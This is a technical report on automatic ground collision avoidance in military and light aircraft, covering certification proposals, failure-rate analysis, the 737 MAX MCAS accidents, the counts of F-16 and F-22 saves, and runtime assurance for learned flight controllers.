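The system inhibits itself when it cannot verify the data it needs, as with the doubtful orientation sensors described earlier. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues recommend that it go into standby when errors in position, altitude or airspeed become too large for it to work properly. They recommend a limit below 200 feet for errors in satellite altitude. If satellite navigation fails, they advise against switching to altitude from air pressure, although the standards for terrain warning systems allow this. A radio altimeter could serve as a cross-check but not as the main source, because it sometimes gives false readings.

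Terrain data needs the same scrutiny. LeClair and colleagues report that inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data caused nearly all the major or hazardous deficiencies that engineers first found in the military versions. Software can recognise a gap in the map or an impossible spike, but a hill mapped 100 metres too low is much more difficult to detect because the wrong height looks as plausible as the right one. The safety buffer has to cover such errors as far as it can.

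Inhibiting the system reduces protection only slightly, because the system is so rarely needed. Based on the accident figures given earlier, ground collision avoidance could prevent about one fatal light-aircraft accident every 390,000 flight hours. If the system spent a random 1 percent of its time in standby, there would be one additional fatal accident every 39 million hours. There would be more if data tended to fail where the danger was greatest, for example in deep valleys that block satellite signals. LeClair and colleagues call for an immediate alert so that pilots know they have lost their protection.

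### Military and civil approval

The US Air Force certifies its own aircraft and bears the losses from ground collisions, so it can directly weigh the crashes a new system might cause against those it would prevent. Griffin and colleagues describe a business case that predicted the system would save billions of dollars and hundreds of pilots' lives. They also report that, in tests, the digital version was effective against every past F-16 ground collision in which the landing gear was up.

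A civil regulator approves equipment for private owners and their passengers, most of whom know little about its risks. LeClair and colleagues write that flawed safety systems are not tolerated in civil light aircraft because they could erode public trust. Yet any system that helps fly an aircraft carries some risk of harm, so a regulator that demanded zero risk could never approve one.

Auto GCAS has no complete route to civil approval. LeClair and colleagues at the contractor Blackbird Aerospace proposed one to the FAA in July 2024, but it is not FAA policy. Their plan covers single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds, which face the least restrictive requirements and have a high rate of controlled flight into terrain. Under the current rules for small aircraft, the FAA sets the safety outcome and the manufacturer proposes how to demonstrate it. The plan bases its method on existing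 guidance for autopilots, terrain warnings, traffic collision avoidance and navigation databases.

Some of this guidance conflicts with what Auto GCAS has to do. For example, the flight manual for one autopilot in the Piper Cherokee requires the pilot to disconnect it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on an approach. An automatic recovery may have to start below those heights. Manufacturers set these limits during certification and could add an exception for emergencies. Airlines would also need a change to an FAA rule that bars autopilot use below 500 feet in cruising flight.

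The terrain warning standard creates a different problem by requiring very early warnings in shallow descents. LeClair and colleagues converted its requirements for cruising flight into available time. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute must receive a warning with 9 seconds left, and one descending at 250 feet per minute with 51 seconds left. The standard's limits on needless warnings are also too loose, since every activation in their flight tests satisfied them, including those the test pilots considered nuisances. They therefore propose to keep the standard's height targets but not its timing. In cruising flight, a recovery would have to clear the terrain by 200 feet, and the system could not activate while the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet above the ground.

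### Functional independence from the autopilot

An autopilot moves the control surfaces with small motors called servos. If a fault drives a servo to the end of its travel at full speed, which engineers call a hardover, the aircraft can pitch or roll violently. FAA rules require that a single malfunction not cause a hardover in more than one axis, such as pitch and roll together. An automatic recovery needs both, so a single fault in the recovery system could break the rule.

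LeClair and colleagues make Auto GCAS functionally independent of the autopilot. If it shared the autopilot's monitoring and limits, it would have to meet the requirements for an autopilot itself. Instead, it sends its commands to a certified autopilot, which keeps its own monitoring and limits. At worst, a single fault in Auto GCAS makes it request the wrong manoeuvre, which the autopilot then flies at its normal rates. Autopilots already accept commands from navigation equipment during instrument landings, where a wrong signal has a similar effect.

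This arrangement makes a fault gentler and gives the pilot more time to notice it. But a smooth turn towards a mountain can still kill everyone on board, and LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that a single fault could become catastrophic without good alerts and a timely response. The arrangement also limits how hard the aircraft can pull in a real recovery, so the recovery has to begin earlier. The F-16's coupler can command 5 g, so it has to meet a much stricter standard.

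### Failure classes and hourly limits

The FAA grades failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the outcome, the rarer the failure has to be. LeClair and colleagues apply these grades to three ways in which Auto GCAS can go wrong:

| Event | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 10⁻³ per flight hour in cruise (one in 1,000 hours) |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ per flight hour near airports, 10⁻⁵ in cruise |
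| Failed rescue, in which the system acts but the aircraft still hits the ground | Catastrophic | 10⁻³ per flight hour |

The plan allows up to one nuisance activation every ten hours for aircraft that fly continuously at low level in mountains. The Cessna software in the Van Nuys replay activated twice an hour, or 20 times that rate, although some of those activations were warranted.

An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a bad terrain map or a serious error in the predicted path. LeClair and colleagues rate it as major at a safe height and hazardous where it could cause a collision, most likely in cloud, at night or near the ground. They say the rating depends heavily on the situation. They also compare it with an existing risk in light aircraft with automatic stall protection, which may push the nose down in normal flight if ice blocks the airspeed sensor. They consider this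 failure more likely than a false terrain recovery and potentially more severe.

The limits come from FAA guidance on TCAS, the traffic collision avoidance system. For a light single-engine aircraft, the FAA normally requires hazardous failures to be rarer than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the proposed limit for cruising flight is about as strict as usual. The limit near airports is ten times looser. This is odd for a ground collision system, since a wrong manoeuvre is most dangerous close to the ground. LeClair and colleagues would compensate by strongly suppressing takeovers near airports, which reduces protection there, as described earlier.

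The limit on failed rescues makes little sense as an hourly rate. The TCAS guidance allows the equipment to fail to do its job once per 1,000 hours. Light aircraft have about one preventable fatal accident every 390,000 hours, so even a system that failed at every rescue would stay far below that limit. A useful limit would be on the share of rescue attempts that fail, and LeClair and colleagues reason in those terms elsewhere in the plan.

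### The risk ratio

To judge whether the system improves safety overall, LeClair and colleagues borrow another measure from traffic collision avoidance, the risk ratio used earlier in the calculation about bolder flying. Their text describes it as the risk without the system divided by the risk with it, but their formula and their interpretation of the results have the risk with the system on top. A ratio near zero means the system prevents almost all collisions. At one, the system makes no difference, and above one, it makes flying more dangerous.

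Collisions can still happen with the system installed for three reasons. Let N be the number it was never designed to prevent, such as those with the landing gear down, U the number of failed rescues and I the number of induced collisions, which the system itself causes. If B is the number of collisions expected without the system, then

risk ratio = (N + U + I) / B

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, 20 still happen because it wasn't designed to prevent them and 5 because a rescue fails, and the system causes 1 new collision by steering a safe aircraft into the ground. The risk ratio is (20 + 5 + 1) / 100 = 0.26, so the fleet has 74 fewer collisions. Since the system prevents 75 collisions, it would still reduce the total if it caused 74.

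No regulator would accept that. In the formula, an additional induced collision counts as much as an additional failed rescue, and either would raise the ratio to 0.27. LeClair and colleagues nevertheless argue that induced collisions should be much rarer. A failed rescue usually leaves people who were already about to crash no worse off, whereas an induced collision kills people who were in no danger.

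A system that reduces collisions across the fleet can also make its most careful pilots less safe. Suppose one group of pilots in this fleet flies so carefully that its risk of hitting the ground is a hundredth of the average. For the same amount of flying, these pilots would have 1 collision without the system. With it, they would have 0.2 that it cannot prevent, 0.05 from failed rescues and still 1 induced collision, because a software fault does not depend on how carefully they fly. That gives them a risk ratio of 1.25. Few pilots could be confident of belonging to such a group, since flying experience did not influence CFIT rates in the Air Force, but a low limit on induced collisions protects any who do.

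The proposed hourly limits do not guarantee a risk ratio below one. The system might prevent one fatal accident in 390,000 hours. Over that time, the limit for cruising flight would allow about four erroneous activations that create a risk of collision, and the system would do more harm than good if more than about a quarter of them ended in a crash. Near airports the limit would allow 39, so even two crashes would outweigh the benefit. This calculation assumes that preventable accidents are equally common in both phases of flight, which is unlikely, but it shows how much the plan depends on pilots stopping a false recovery in time.

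### Why flight tests are not enough

Nobody could confirm such low failure rates by flight testing. If a test programme records no failures, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of hours flown. A team would therefore need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and LeClair and colleagues flew 61 hours.

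Auto GCAS is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same response. An error in its logic will recur whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, but those conditions may be very rare. Intermittent faults are harder to find because they may not recur. LeClair and colleagues therefore consider Monte Carlo simulation necessary, in which a computer flies a very large number of cases with randomly chosen conditions. They also want engineers to vary the simulation's assumptions and see how much the results change.

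In a University of Tulsa evaluation, Hook and colleagues built an autopilot to fly the recoveries of a simulated Cessna 172 and compared its flight paths with those that NASA's software predicted. They examined the effects of speed, bank angle, vertical speed, weight, wind and starting altitude. The random simulations described earlier also produced hundreds of failed rescues, which no test pilot could safely fly.

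But Hook and colleagues measured protection and nuisance, and neither gives the rate of induced collisions. To estimate that rate, engineers would have to add map errors, sensor faults and software defects to otherwise safe simulated flights, and they can add only the faults they think of. The copy-and-paste error that sent the wrong values to the Learjet's ailerons was discovered in flight, and a simulation without the same faulty connection would have missed it. Flight tests are still needed to check that the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one and to reveal faults that nobody expected.

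### An allowance for last-resort systems only

A conventional safety assessment assumes that the aircraft is flying normally and asks how often a new function might put it in danger. By that standard, a function that failed catastrophically once in 1,000 uses would be unacceptable. LeClair and colleagues argue that Auto GCAS is different because the aircraft is already close to a crash when the system acts. They propose that the system should fail less often than an average pilot would with the same time available. If one in 1,000 pilots would crash from that point, the system should fail in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts.

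The software in the Tulsa simulations failed in about 1.5 percent of its attempts, 15 times the rate in this example. It may still be adequate, because some of the simulated aircraft started in situations where far more than one in 1,000 pilots would have crashed. A fair comparison would require knowing how often pilots would crash in the same situations, which can't be worked out from the Air Force testers' risk bands.

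The rule also depends on a late trigger. If the system took over while nearly every pilot could still recover, it would have to be almost perfect to pass. If it waited until half of all pilots would crash, it would pass even if it failed in 40 percent of its attempts. LeClair and colleagues do not mean to excuse poor performance, and they note that a system that rarely succeeded would not be worth its cost.

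They warn twice that the allowance covers only systems such as TCAS and Auto GCAS, which can turn an already catastrophic situation back into a normal one. The allowance is "not generally applicable to automated or autonomous system failure rates." Software that flies an aircraft from take-off to landing starts from safe conditions, so each of its crashes is an additional loss. At one crash per 1,000 flights, such software would be far more dangerous than the pilots it replaced.

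### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, automatic software had pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. LeClair and colleagues cite these crashes as evidence that a manufacturer must show how many crashes a safety system might cause as well as how many it would prevent.

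The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA (2020) explained in its review that the MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. As the aircraft approaches a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS corrects this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. MCAS was therefore part of the aircraft's ordinary handling, and the allowance for last-resort systems would not have applied to it.

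MCAS acts on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, someone had mis-calibrated the replacement sensor during an earlier repair and nobody had noticed. The aircraft's computers can detect a broken wire and mark the reading as invalid, but they still label a mis-calibrated sensor's wrong reading as valid, so MCAS did not reject it.

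Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch also reset MCAS. If the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. It added the same amount each time, regardless of the stabiliser's position, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. MCAS activated more than two dozen times on the 11-minute Lion Air flight, according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

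**What pilots and regulators knew.** According to the newspaper The Columbian, Boeing's chief technical pilot had every mention of MCAS removed from the flight manual. Closer scrutiny of the software might have led the FAA to require simulator training, which Boeing wanted to spare its customers. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reported that Boeing failed to submit certification documents about changes that significantly increased MCAS's power to lower the nose. FAA flight test staff knew of the changes. The certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told investigators that they did not, according to a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

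The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but limitations in that process still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Columbian reported that the FAA had delegated all 91 of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing by March 2017.

The original safety assessment also relied on pilots to recognise a fault and respond correctly. There was some evidence that they could. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew had the same problem, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA inferred that an average crew could do the same, and nine days after the first crash it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. Four months later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US accident investigation agency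 (NTSB), said that the crews, who had faced several alarms at once, had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

Boeing then redesigned the software so that safety depended much less on a quick response from the crew:

| Weakness | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One sensor | Two sensors, with MCAS inhibited if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could activate again after each use of the trim switch | One activation until the angle of attack returns to a low value |
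| Authority | Same movement added each time | Stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column |
| Sensor disagreement alert | Only with an optional display | Standard on every aircraft |
| Faulty stabiliser command from a flight computer | Pilots had to react in time | A monitor across both flight computers detects the command and shuts it down |

Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required new pilot training. This time the FAA did not delegate to Boeing any decisions about whether the changes met its rules. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

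The redesigned MCAS disables itself when its two sensors disagree, because comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. This is safe only if the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with MCAS on and off and found it acceptable both ways, although MCAS is still needed to meet the rules on how the controls feel.

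## The record of aircraft and pilots saved

Every automatic takeover carries some risk of causing a crash, so whether Auto GCAS makes flying safer depends on how many crashes it prevents. The latest count is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since 2014. Lockheed Martin gives these figures on its website, and the head of its Israeli division repeated them in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il. The F-22 has its own version, which adds between one and three saves, depending on the source.

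### Why the published counts differ

The US Air Force's own figures are slightly lower. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a web page of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The extra pilot in each count was presumably the second pilot in a two-seat F-16.

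The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by April 2022, which does not fit this series. Seven months later, Cremedas's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) reported 11 F-16s and three F-22s, and quoted Colonel Matthew Crowell of the Air Force Safety Center as saying that 15 people were alive because of the system. Twelve people in 11 F-16s and three in F-22s make 15, so The Aviationist's 12 was probably the number of F-16 pilots. Adding the three F-22s to Lockheed Martin's latest figures gives 15 aircraft and 16 people.

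The F-16 count reached ten within six years of the system's introduction and has risen by only two in the six years since. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. Pilots may be getting into fewer deadly situations, or the Air Force and Lockheed Martin may have become slower to publish new saves.

### Who confirms a save

According to Asia Times, the Air Force Safety Center can take up to three months to review each possible save. Investigators can use flight data to see what the system did, but they rely partly on interviews with the pilot to judge whether the pilot would otherwise have crashed.

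These judgements differed over three F-22 incidents described in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In the F-22, the pilot sets a minimum altitude and the software treats it as an artificial floor. The F-16 and F-35 versions work out the recovery height from the terrain below.

In December 2016 a disoriented F-22 pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute without realising it. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds before the aircraft would have reached the water. The pilot pulled out at 1,430 feet, and the system never took control. The Safety Center still counts this as a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have gone through the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water.

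In June 2020 another pilot became disoriented in cloud over Alaska and banked to 135 degrees while looking at a display. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

In March 2021, a pilot looking for his opponent in a practice dogfight dived towards the Pacific at 42 degrees and about 800 miles per hour. The system took over at 4,520 feet, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water. At that rate of descent, the system could have started the same recovery about two seconds later and still avoided the water.

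The Safety Center and the F-22 programme office count all three incidents as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska incident, following an analysis by a Defense Department safety office. The company told Popular Science that it lacked the onboard data for the analysis it normally performs on F-16 activations. Excluding the 2016 incident seems right, because a warning prompted the pilot to recover and the system did not take over. The 2021 incident is harder to classify, since the pilot might have noticed the dive in the remaining two seconds.

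### The Arizona training flight of May 2016

On 5 May 2016 a foreign student pilot with the call sign Ocho was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Kamlet, 2016) describes an exercise in which two F-16s flew directly at each other and passed, after which each pilot tried to outmanoeuvre the other. It was the student's first flight of this kind. He selected full afterburner, the engine's highest thrust, and turned so hard that the load reached 8.4 g, according to The Aviationist.

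Pilots under such a load usually notice their vision narrowing before they faint. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) quotes Ocho as saying that he had always had this warning but that on that day he "didn't get anything". He lost consciousness, and the F-16 kept rolling to about 135 degrees of bank. Its nose dropped, and it dived from about 17,000 feet with the afterburner still on.

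His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, first called "recover" as the aircraft passed 12,320 feet. Two seconds later it was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive, and he called again. Less than two seconds later, as he made his third call, Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet, with 652 knots on the airspeed display. It rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up.

The student woke up, was confused for about a second and saw the ground coming. He pulled back on the stick, which pushed the recovery above the standard 5 g, and cut the throttle to idle. The aircraft levelled out about 3,000 feet above the ground, and he landed safely. O'Sullivan told Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, that he did not know at first whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft. They worked it out from the head-up display recording. Aviation Week's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* later published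 that recording.

The recovery began unusually high for a system that acts at the last moment. Kamlet explains that the software assumed the afterburner would stay on and the pilot would stay unconscious, so it allowed for a larger loss of altitude. The speed and steep dive explain much of the remaining height. The aircraft's true speed was about 375 metres per second, or 1.12 times the speed of sound, which is faster than the airspeed display showed because the display reads low in thin air.

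The earlier formula for height lost in a dive gives about 4,800 feet for a 5 g pull from 55 degrees at that speed, and a one-second roll adds another 1,000. The ground was probably about 1,400 feet above sea level, because Shapiro says the aircraft descended to just under 4,400 feet and Kamlet puts its lowest point about 3,000 feet above the ground. The margin was therefore about 1,600 feet, which the aircraft would have covered in about a second and a half. Continued acceleration would have reduced the margin further. Although the takeover began more than 7,000 feet above the ground, it came about as late as the nuisance budget requires.

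### Whether the pilots would have recovered unaided

The student woke up at almost the same moment as the takeover, so he might conceivably have saved himself. A 9 g pull, close to the peak he reached, would have needed only about 3,450 feet including the roll, so he would have had almost four seconds to start it. But he would have had to realise that the aircraft was partly upside down, roll it upright, and then pull 9 g just after fainting at 8.4 g. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives an average of 12 seconds of incapacitation after such a faint, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. The student was quicker than that, though the takeover may have helped to wake him.

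In a crash two years later, the pilot regained consciousness too late to pull out of the dive. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a practice flight by the Thunderbirds, its display team, on 4 April 2018. One pilot flew upside down for 22 seconds, which reduced his tolerance of the hard pull that followed. He then began a half loop towards the ground, reached 8.56 g and lost consciousness about 3,500 feet up, in a 68-degree dive. About two seconds later, the aircraft passed the height of about 2,300 feet below which it could not recover safely. The pilot began to move the controls again one second before impact.

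Counting saves as prevented crashes assumes that every one of those aircraft would otherwise have crashed. If the 12 F-16 crews had an average 10 percent chance of recovering on their own, the system prevented about 11 crashes. The F-22 incidents suggest that the chance was higher in some cases, but the average would have to be very high for the system to have prevented only a few crashes.

### Crash rates before and after

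Comparing ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014 would avoid these guesses. It would also show whether pilots had started to fly more boldly, which a count of saves cannot show. No such comparison appears to be public.

Shapiro recounts that the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of accident data about spatial disorientation that also left out flying hours. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind the decision and found that it "did not have denominators". After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. His findings helped restart the programme.

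The Air Force used historical accident rates to forecast that Auto GCAS would save more than 14 F-16s over the type's remaining service life. Twelve saves in 12 years are of the same order, so the Safety Center is probably not counting large numbers of harmless activations as saves. This is a weak check because the forecast does not include the length of that service life.

### Crashes that still happened

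Some F-16s have hit the ground since 2014, but many had no Auto GCAS. According to Popular Science, only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system in 2022, compared with all active F-22s and nearly all of its F-35As. Captain Dubois's crash in the Middle East in December 2014 came less than three months after installation began. The Accident Investigation Board attributed it to a descent he did not recognise, and added that he had deliberately gone below the minimum safe altitude beforehand, which left him less time to notice.

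The Thunderbirds pilot fainted in a dive, much like the Arizona student, and a working Auto GCAS would have had about two seconds to begin a recovery. This crash is harder to interpret, though, because it isn't clear whether the aircraft had the system or whether the pilot had switched it off. A display team would have a reason to switch it off, because the team flies close to the ground on purpose. The U.S. Air Force report's long list of abbreviations does not include Auto GCAS, so the investigators probably did not discuss it.

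An F-16 that crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023 had Auto GCAS but lost it in flight. Part of the aircraft's electrical supply failed eleven seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in less than 30 seconds the aircraft lost both Auto GCAS and its inertial navigation system, which displays its heading and its attitude relative to the horizon. Investigators could not determine the original fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* states that the pilot ejected 2 minutes and 41 seconds after take-off and had minor injuries.

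Seven months later, another F-16 crashed in South Korea, near Kunsan. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the accident to the failure of the unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation. The pilot lost the main flight instruments in bad weather and had to rely on a standby attitude indicator. Auto GCAS gets its position and velocity from the same kind of unit, so it could hardly have worked if this aircraft had it.

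Neither Korean crash counts as controlled flight into terrain, because the aircraft were not working properly. But both show an important limit of the safeguard against disorientation. A fault that takes out the main instruments in cloud makes the pilot much more likely to become disoriented, and it can also disable the safeguard.

Thuloweit also mentions that the test squadron at Edwards works on fixes for Auto GCAS problems found in the field. The system has therefore had faults, though none of these crashes is a confirmed case of a working system failing to pull an F-16 up in time.

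### The 98 percent projection

AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the ground collisions that kill F-16 pilots. This figure is a projection from past accidents, which engineers re-created to see whether an automatic recovery would have cleared the terrain. The re-creations assume that the system is installed and turned on, that its sensors work, and that its map is accurate.

Twelve saves are too few to confirm such a high figure. Suppose that all 12 F-16 saves were genuine and that the system never failed when an equipped aircraft needed it. The lower 95 percent confidence limit on its success rate would be 78 percent, because a system that worked 78 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row:

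0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The Air Force would need about 150 saves without a failure to support a rate of 98 percent with the same confidence. One failure alongside the 12 saves would lower the limit to about 68 percent.

The flight tests provide a much larger sample. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which puts the upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 560. These results are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works once the system triggers it. But the crews planned those runs and flew them in a carefully maintained aircraft, so the tests provide little evidence about electrical faults, outdated maps or pilots who have switched the system off.

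The share of a fleet that has the system can matter more than the system's success rate. If two-thirds of F-16s have a system that prevents 98 percent of ground collisions, and all F-16s face the same risk, the fleet avoids about 65 percent of the ground collisions it would otherwise have.

### What the system is worth

The published estimates of savings cover different aircraft and periods. Shapiro gives the first three, and Lockheed Martin's website the other two:

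| Estimate | Aircraft saved | Lives saved | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapes's calculation for Auto GCAS | – | – | $65 in aircraft purchases per dollar spent |
| F-16s, remaining service life | Upward of 14 | 10 | More than $530 million |
| F-16s, F-22s and F-35s together | – | – | Possibly more than $18 billion |
| F-35s, service life of the fleet | More than 26 | – | – |
| Ground and mid-air collision avoidance together, over 15 years | 34 | 25 | $2.3 billion |

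The F-16 estimate values each aircraft at about $38 million, so the 12 saved so far would be worth roughly $450 million. The $18 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If the F-35 accounted for most of it and avoided 26 crashes, each crash would have to cost more than $600 million, far more than the aircraft's price. The estimate must have assumed many more prevented crashes or included other costs. Asia Times reported that the F-35A had no saves by mid-2020, when 92 percent of the Air Force's F-35As had the software, and none of the later counts includes an F-35A save.

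The F-16 forecast also includes fewer lives saved than aircraft saved, probably because some pilots would have ejected. The counts of actual saves include everyone on board. At the forecast's ratio of 10 lives to 14 aircraft, saving 12 F-16s would prevent about nine deaths, whereas Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, told Cremedas that he had watched pilots go from resisting the system to asking when their own aircraft would get it. Other air forces are now buying it. These purchases are less direct evidence that pilots accept the system, because governments make the decisions, but an air force has little reason to pay for equipment it expects its pilots to switch off.

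The US Navy began looking for suppliers of automatic ground collision avoidance for its Super Hornets and Growlers in November 2025. These aircraft already have a terrain warning system, and the upgrade would connect its map computer to the flight controls so that the aircraft could recover by themselves. The Navy said in its budget request that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives required the Navy to produce a purchasing plan by March 2026. By September the Navy was ready to begin installation, Aviation Week reported.

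Israel's December 2026 contract for its F-16s is worth tens of millions of dollars.

Taiwan decided in 2019 to install the system but is still waiting for it. Its older F-16s have analogue flight computers, which cannot run the software without the hybrid digital upgrade described earlier. In January 2026 one of these aircraft crashed into the sea. Taiwan's air force then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask that the work be sped up, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The United States released new flight control software for joint testing in July and began shipping conversion kits in batches. Taiwan had planned to finish the work in 2026 but now expects to finish at the end of 2028.

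## Runtime assurance when software flies the aircraft

Auto GCAS saved these aircraft partly because their pilots were normally competent. The system does nothing when it detects that its data may be unreliable, since the pilot can fly without it, and after a recovery it returns control to the same pilot. Both choices are riskier when the primary controller is a neural network that learned to fly by trial and error. Such a controller may do something its developers never saw in simulation, and may do it again as soon as it regains control.

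In other ways a learned controller is easier to supervise than a pilot. It has no comfort threshold, and it can't switch the safeguard off unless its designers give it a way to. A needless takeover therefore reduces performance somewhat but doesn't lead to the loss of all protection, as needless warnings did when pilots turned off their warning systems.

### The architecture

The usual design has the same parts as Auto GCAS: a primary controller, a monitor, decision logic and a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. The monitor checks each command the primary controller proposes, such as a roll rate, and the decision logic passes it on or replaces it.

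In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) require the safeguard to keep the aircraft within its limits and, as far as that allows, stay close to what the primary controller requested. This reverses the priorities of Auto GCAS, which puts avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions. Unlike the F-16's designers, who needed the pilot's consent, designers who supervise software do not need consent from the software.

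The safeguard doesn't depend on how the primary controller works internally, so engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again each time they change the controller. This saves a lot of testing. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate through flight testing alone, a team would need about three billion hours without a failure, and would have to start again after every update. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

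ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this design into a standard practice called F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. F3269 allows a manufacturer to use a function too complex to certify by conventional methods, provided that simpler parts keep its behaviour within bounds. The manufacturer must supply a safety monitor that detects when the function is about to exceed those bounds, a switch that disconnects it, and one or more recovery functions to replace it. These parts and the data they rely on need a level of assurance that matches the danger.

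The monitor must be more reliable when a learned controller is flying than it had to be on the F-16. The F-16's designers could run the terrain prediction on ordinary computers without a backup, because a competent pilot is still in control if the monitor fails to act. With a learned controller, the same failure may leave the aircraft without a competent pilot.

### Switching to a fallback

The first form of runtime assurance, which engineers often call the Simplex architecture, replaces the primary controller's command completely. Let x be the state of the aircraft (its position, speed, attitude and so on), u_des the command that the primary controller wants, u_b the fallback's command and u_act the command the aircraft receives. If x⁺ is the state that u_des would lead to in the next step and S is the safe set, then

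u_act = u_des if x⁺ is in S, and u_act = u_b otherwise

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car has not hit the wall, but no braking can stop it in time, so it is outside the safe set.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to define S. An explicit method uses a formula for the boundary of S that engineers worked out beforehand. An implicit method predicts the path the fallback would follow from the present state and checks that it stays within the limits. Auto GCAS uses the implicit method, since it predicts its own pull-up.

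Switching is simple to check, but it takes all control away even if a small correction would be enough. It can also cause what *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls "chattering". A controller that does not account for the safeguard repeats its unsafe command as soon as it regains control, and the aircraft oscillates between the controller and the safeguard.

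### Filtering commands

The second form makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft in the safe set. In each cycle, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_des‖²

while satisfying the control barrier function condition

∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. f(x) describes how the state changes without any command, and G(x) describes how strongly each command affects the state. The gradient ∇h(x) lists how much the margin changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The positive number α sets how fast the margin may shrink.

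Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude and the command is its vertical speed, w. The margin h is the height above the minimum, and the condition becomes w ≥ −αh. With α = 0.2 per second, an aircraft 100 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 20 metres per second. If the controller commands a descent of 15 metres per second, the filter passes it unchanged. If it commands 30, the filter reduces it to 20. The limit falls to 2 metres per second at 10 metres and to zero at the minimum, so the aircraft can approach the minimum altitude and fly along it but cannot cross it.

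A real aircraft can't change its vertical speed instantly, so the condition must also restrict its acceleration, as in the nuisance-free design by Altunkaya and Özkol. Choosing h is difficult because the aircraft may be unable to carry out any command that satisfies the condition, which would leave the filter with no valid answer.

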